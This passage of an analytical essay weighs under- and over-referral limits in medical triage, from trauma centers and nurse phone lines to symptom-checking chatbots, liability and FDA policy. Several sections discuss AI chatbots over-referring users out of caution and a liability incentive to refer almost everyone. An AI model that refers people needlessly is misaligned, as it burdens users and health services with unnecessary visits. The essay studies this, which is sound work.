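Medicine has set limits on both kinds of error for decades, most explicitly for injuries. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2014) gives targets for deciding which patients to take to a major trauma center. Under-triage should stay below 5%, or at 1% or less if a region counts only potentially preventable deaths at other hospitals. Over-triage is acceptable at 25% to 35% of the patients sent to the trauma center, a precision of 65% to 75%.

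The American College of Surgeons prioritizes avoiding under-triage because delays can kill, whereas over-triage has little medical effect on the patient and mainly burdens the hospital. It makes an exception for disasters with mass casualties, when over-triage can also cause deaths and staff should minimize it. The acceptable rate of over-triage therefore depends on how much spare capacity the hospitals have.

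In *Trauma Team Activation*, the trauma surgeon Schellenberg writes that the College monitors under-triage at the centers it verifies but only suggests a range for over-triage. She also reports that her own center had an under-triage rate of 16% in one year, but only 14% of the under-triaged patients needed emergency surgery or a procedure to stop bleeding, or died in the hospital. The average missed case was much less serious than the worst one, so a threshold based on the worst case would be too low for most patients.

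Even the meaning of "5%" depends on the denominator. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation* examined Swedish rules for calling out a full trauma team. Under the older rules, 50 severely injured patients did not get a full team. That is 4.8% of the 1,037 patients for whom staff called no full team, which meets the American target, but 53.8% of the 93 severely injured patients. The College's guide uses the calculation that gives the lower figure as its worked example.

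Trauma systems seldom meet both limits. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* cites a review of 21 studies in which under-triage ranged from 1% to 71.9% and over-triage from 19% to 79%. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* states that no system serving a whole region keeps under-triage within the American limit of 5%, or a Dutch limit of 10%, with acceptable over-triage. Improvements can also fade. In *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026) studied 281,268 injured patients and found that new guidelines immediately cut the rate of under-triage by 15.2%, but the rate then rose by 2.4% a year.

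### Limits on the telephone

Telephone triage is closer to what a chatbot does. *Call Center Metrics for Meeting the Quadruple Aims* (Schmitt, 2018) describes the benchmarks of a children's call center in Colorado. The center aims to miss no child who needs the emergency department now. Since that is impossible without some over-referral, it accepts an over-referral rate of up to 10% among the children it sends there. A nurse whose rate exceeds 20% gets an improvement plan.

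Missing no cases is a goal that nurses do not always meet. AHRQ PSNet's *Host hospital 24-hour underreferral rate* summarizes a study that matched calls to a children's hospital with its admission records. The nurses who triaged the calls had under-referred more than 5% of them, often for common illnesses such as gastroenteritis.

Call centers can accept a cautious first step because someone can check it. Schmitt calls a second review by the child's own doctor the most powerful way to reduce over-referral, and says it can halve the number of emergency referrals. England's urgent care line, NHS 111, also uses second reviews. Under NHS England's *Integrated urgent care key performance indicators 2025/26*, which apply from April 2026, a clinician should review at least 95% of calls that initially lead to one of the two less urgent kinds of ambulance. The standard is 80% for these calls combined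 with those directed to an emergency treatment center.

These reviews change many decisions. Patient Safety Learning's *111 callers eight times more likely to abandon calls in some areas* quotes one provider whose clinicians checked over 70% of such ambulance decisions in one January. Ambulances went to only 20% of those cases.

None of the six current NHS indicators directly limits either error rate. An earlier set, in NHS England's *Integrated urgent care*, required at least 15% of callers to receive self-care advice after speaking to a clinician. The current list has no such minimum, but its standards for clinical review are stricter.

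### A chatbot with no clinician behind it

The numerical limits for trauma don't transfer to chatbots, because chatbot users are much less likely to have an emergency than people hurt in car crashes. With 20 emergencies among 1,000 users and a sensitivity of 95%, keeping over-triage at 35% of those sent to emergency care would require a specificity of 99%. Meeting the Colorado limit of 10% would require 99.8%. The trauma target for under-triage, however, would be too easy to meet. A chatbot that told all 1,000 people to stay at home would meet it with an under-triage rate of 2%, using the same calculation that gave Sweden its 4.8%.

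The reason for tolerating over-triage is also weaker for chatbots than for ambulance crews. An injured person in an ambulance is going to a hospital anyway, so over-triage only sends them to a larger one. A chatbot's mistake can send someone who could have stayed home to spend the night in a waiting room.

A second check by nurses would make the cautious system much more accurate. Suppose nurses called everyone the system wanted to send, kept 98% of the emergencies and cleared 80% of the others (both rates are invented). They would send 19.4 emergencies and 137 other people per 1,000 users, which is more emergencies and fewer other people than the less cautious system would send on its own. But this would take 706 calls. At the five or six families an hour that Schmitt mentions, that is roughly 120 to 140 hours of nursing, and no free chatbot has nurses hired to do it.

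Without a clinician, nobody catches a missed emergency or corrects an unnecessary referral before the person acts on it. This raises both $C$ and $M$, so it is a reason to improve accuracy and track outcomes, but not in itself a reason for more or less caution. Trauma centers keep registries, and call centers can ask the emergency department about the children they sent, but a chatbot's developer usually doesn't learn whether a user sought care.

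### The case for a lower bar when the history is incomplete

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* makes the best case for escalating more readily when a patient has said little. It describes a woman who tells a chatbot only that her headache began yesterday, not that it came on suddenly as she lifted a suitcase and peaked within seconds. A clinician who knew this little would consider more diagnoses, investigate sooner and ask for more details, because missing a brain hemorrhage is much worse than doing an unnecessary scan.

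There is fairly strong evidence that models don't do this. In the simulated headache consultations by Auger and Scott, a model recognized that it could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases with the normal history, and in only 13.8% when the history was cut to a fifth of its normal content. Patients also don't leave facts out at random. Someone who fears wasting a doctor's time may play down the symptom that matters. Errors of omission are common too. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites a test based on 4,249 treatment decisions in which 76.6% of the models' errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed.

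Strictly speaking, a short history doesn't change the threshold, since $C$ and $M$ stay the same. It changes the risk estimate.

Suppose 1,100 people each report a headache and nothing else. The headache came on suddenly in 100 of them, and 10 of those have a hemorrhage. Among the other 1,000, one does. If a missed hemorrhage is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, referral is justified when the chance of a hemorrhage is above 0.5%.

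| Policy | Unnecessary referrals | Hemorrhages missed | Total cost, in unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone at home | 0 | 11 | 2,200 |
| Refer everyone | 1,089 | 0 | 1,089 |
| Ask about onset, refer if sudden | 90 | 1 | 290 |

With these invented numbers, a system that cannot ask questions should refer everyone, because the average risk of 1% is above the threshold, and it would be unfair to call that overcautious. But a system that can ask one question and get an honest answer does far better. The argument for a lower bar for referral is therefore strongest when a test forbids questions or the user has stopped replying, and much weaker for a chatbot mid-conversation. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* itself rejects blanket referral as another indiscriminate rule and says evaluators should penalize unnecessary escalation too.

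### The case for counting over-referral as harm

The opposing view is that unnecessary referrals shouldn't be called "safe" because they harm people. The person referred may lose money and sleep or undergo needless tests, and other patients may wait longer for care. Each harm is usually small, but the cautious system in the earlier example causes 294 more of them to catch less than one extra emergency.

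These harms are also easy to overlook, because institutions record missed cases far more carefully. Swedish law obliges health care providers to report events that caused, or could have caused, serious harm. Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) turned such reports of faulty telephone triage into test cases in *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*. Of the 64 cases they used, 46 called for immediate care, and waiting at home was the right answer in none of them. A service that learned only from these reports would become steadily more cautious. Research has a similar gap. The safety measures in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, for example, count only missed urgency.

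Ilicki and colleagues argue that a usable triage system must accept some under-triage, because no method can catch every urgent case without referring far too many people. They add that risk-averse tools can shift work onto the staff they were supposed to relieve. Under Sweden's national protocol, a child with unusual thirst or frequent urination, which can be a sign of diabetes, should be seen within a few hours. The designers of the symptom checker in the study deliberately allowed 24 hours if the user denies seven further signs, including vomiting, confusion and breath that smells of acetone. This decision accounts for 14 of the 25 errors that the study scored as under-triage.

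Whether the longer wait is safe enough is debatable, and the study has no data on these children's outcomes. But anyone can inspect the rule, the questions that justify it and the remaining risk, which is rarely possible with a chatbot's threshold.

Both sides accept that a missed emergency is usually worse than an unnecessary visit, and neither defends referring everyone. They disagree about how much worse, often because they have different cases in mind. For a possible brain hemorrhage, a missed emergency may well be thousands of times worse than an unnecessary visit, while for palpitations in a healthy 31-year-old the ratio is far lower. A single level of caution will therefore be wrong for most complaints.

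Whether over-referral is acceptable depends partly on whose burdens are counted. For a patient, a free visit to a nearby clinic may be worth making for a very small reduction in risk. A health service has to consider the other people waiting, and a family far from a hospital may have to sell something to pay for the trip. The most practical difference is the next step, since a cautious first answer uses far fewer resources if it leads to a nurse calling back within the hour than if it leads to an ambulance.

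### Liability

A developer doesn't pay for the visits its chatbot causes, but may have to pay for an emergency the chatbot misses. If the developer put only its own costs into the formula, $C$ and the threshold would both be close to zero, and it would best limit its liability by referring almost everyone. Competition partly offsets this incentive, since people may stop using a chatbot that always tells them to see a doctor.

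Fear of lawsuits already influences human triage. The training that Schmitt describes teaches new nurses about the diseases behind most malpractice claims involving children, such as meningitis and appendicitis. It also covers harmless symptoms that worry parents, and it measures over-referral. None of the tests of language models examined why developers chose their thresholds, so it is only a reasonable guess that liability influences chatbots.

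Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers are lobbying the American regulator to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups rightly argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The effect on over-referral would depend on what counts as poor performance. If only missed emergencies counted, developers would have one more reason to make their models refer patients.

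### What regulators require

American regulators have not yet decided how to treat such systems, and they have set no limit on unnecessary referrals. In August, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2026), issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA paper asks the public 26 questions, proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether its ideas fall within the agency's legal powers. Comments closed on October 19.

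The paper outlines a way to rank products by risk on two scales: autonomy and how much harm a wrong output could do. Autonomy runs from general information, through information that directs someone to act, to actions the software takes itself. Telling a user to go to an emergency department would presumably fall in the middle of that scale. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that products for patients may need stricter controls, because laypeople are less able to spot a mistake.

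That last point applies to both under-referral and over-referral, but the harm scale could easily give more weight to one of them. If regulators rate a product by its worst possible mistake, a missed stroke will decide the rating and thousands of needless appointments will hardly count.

The FDA is also considering competence tests loosely modeled on how clinicians qualify, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Such a test could include patients who should stay at home. But Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes legal experts' doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales in principle but wants the FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal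 definition of a medical device.

That definition may matter more for chatbots than any detail of the scales. MedTech Dive notes that the FDA has authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of which don't use generative AI, and that some AI features reach consumers without any review. If regulators accept OpenAI's disclaimer that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, the product could stay outside rules written for triage devices, and OpenAI could still choose the threshold and keep it private.
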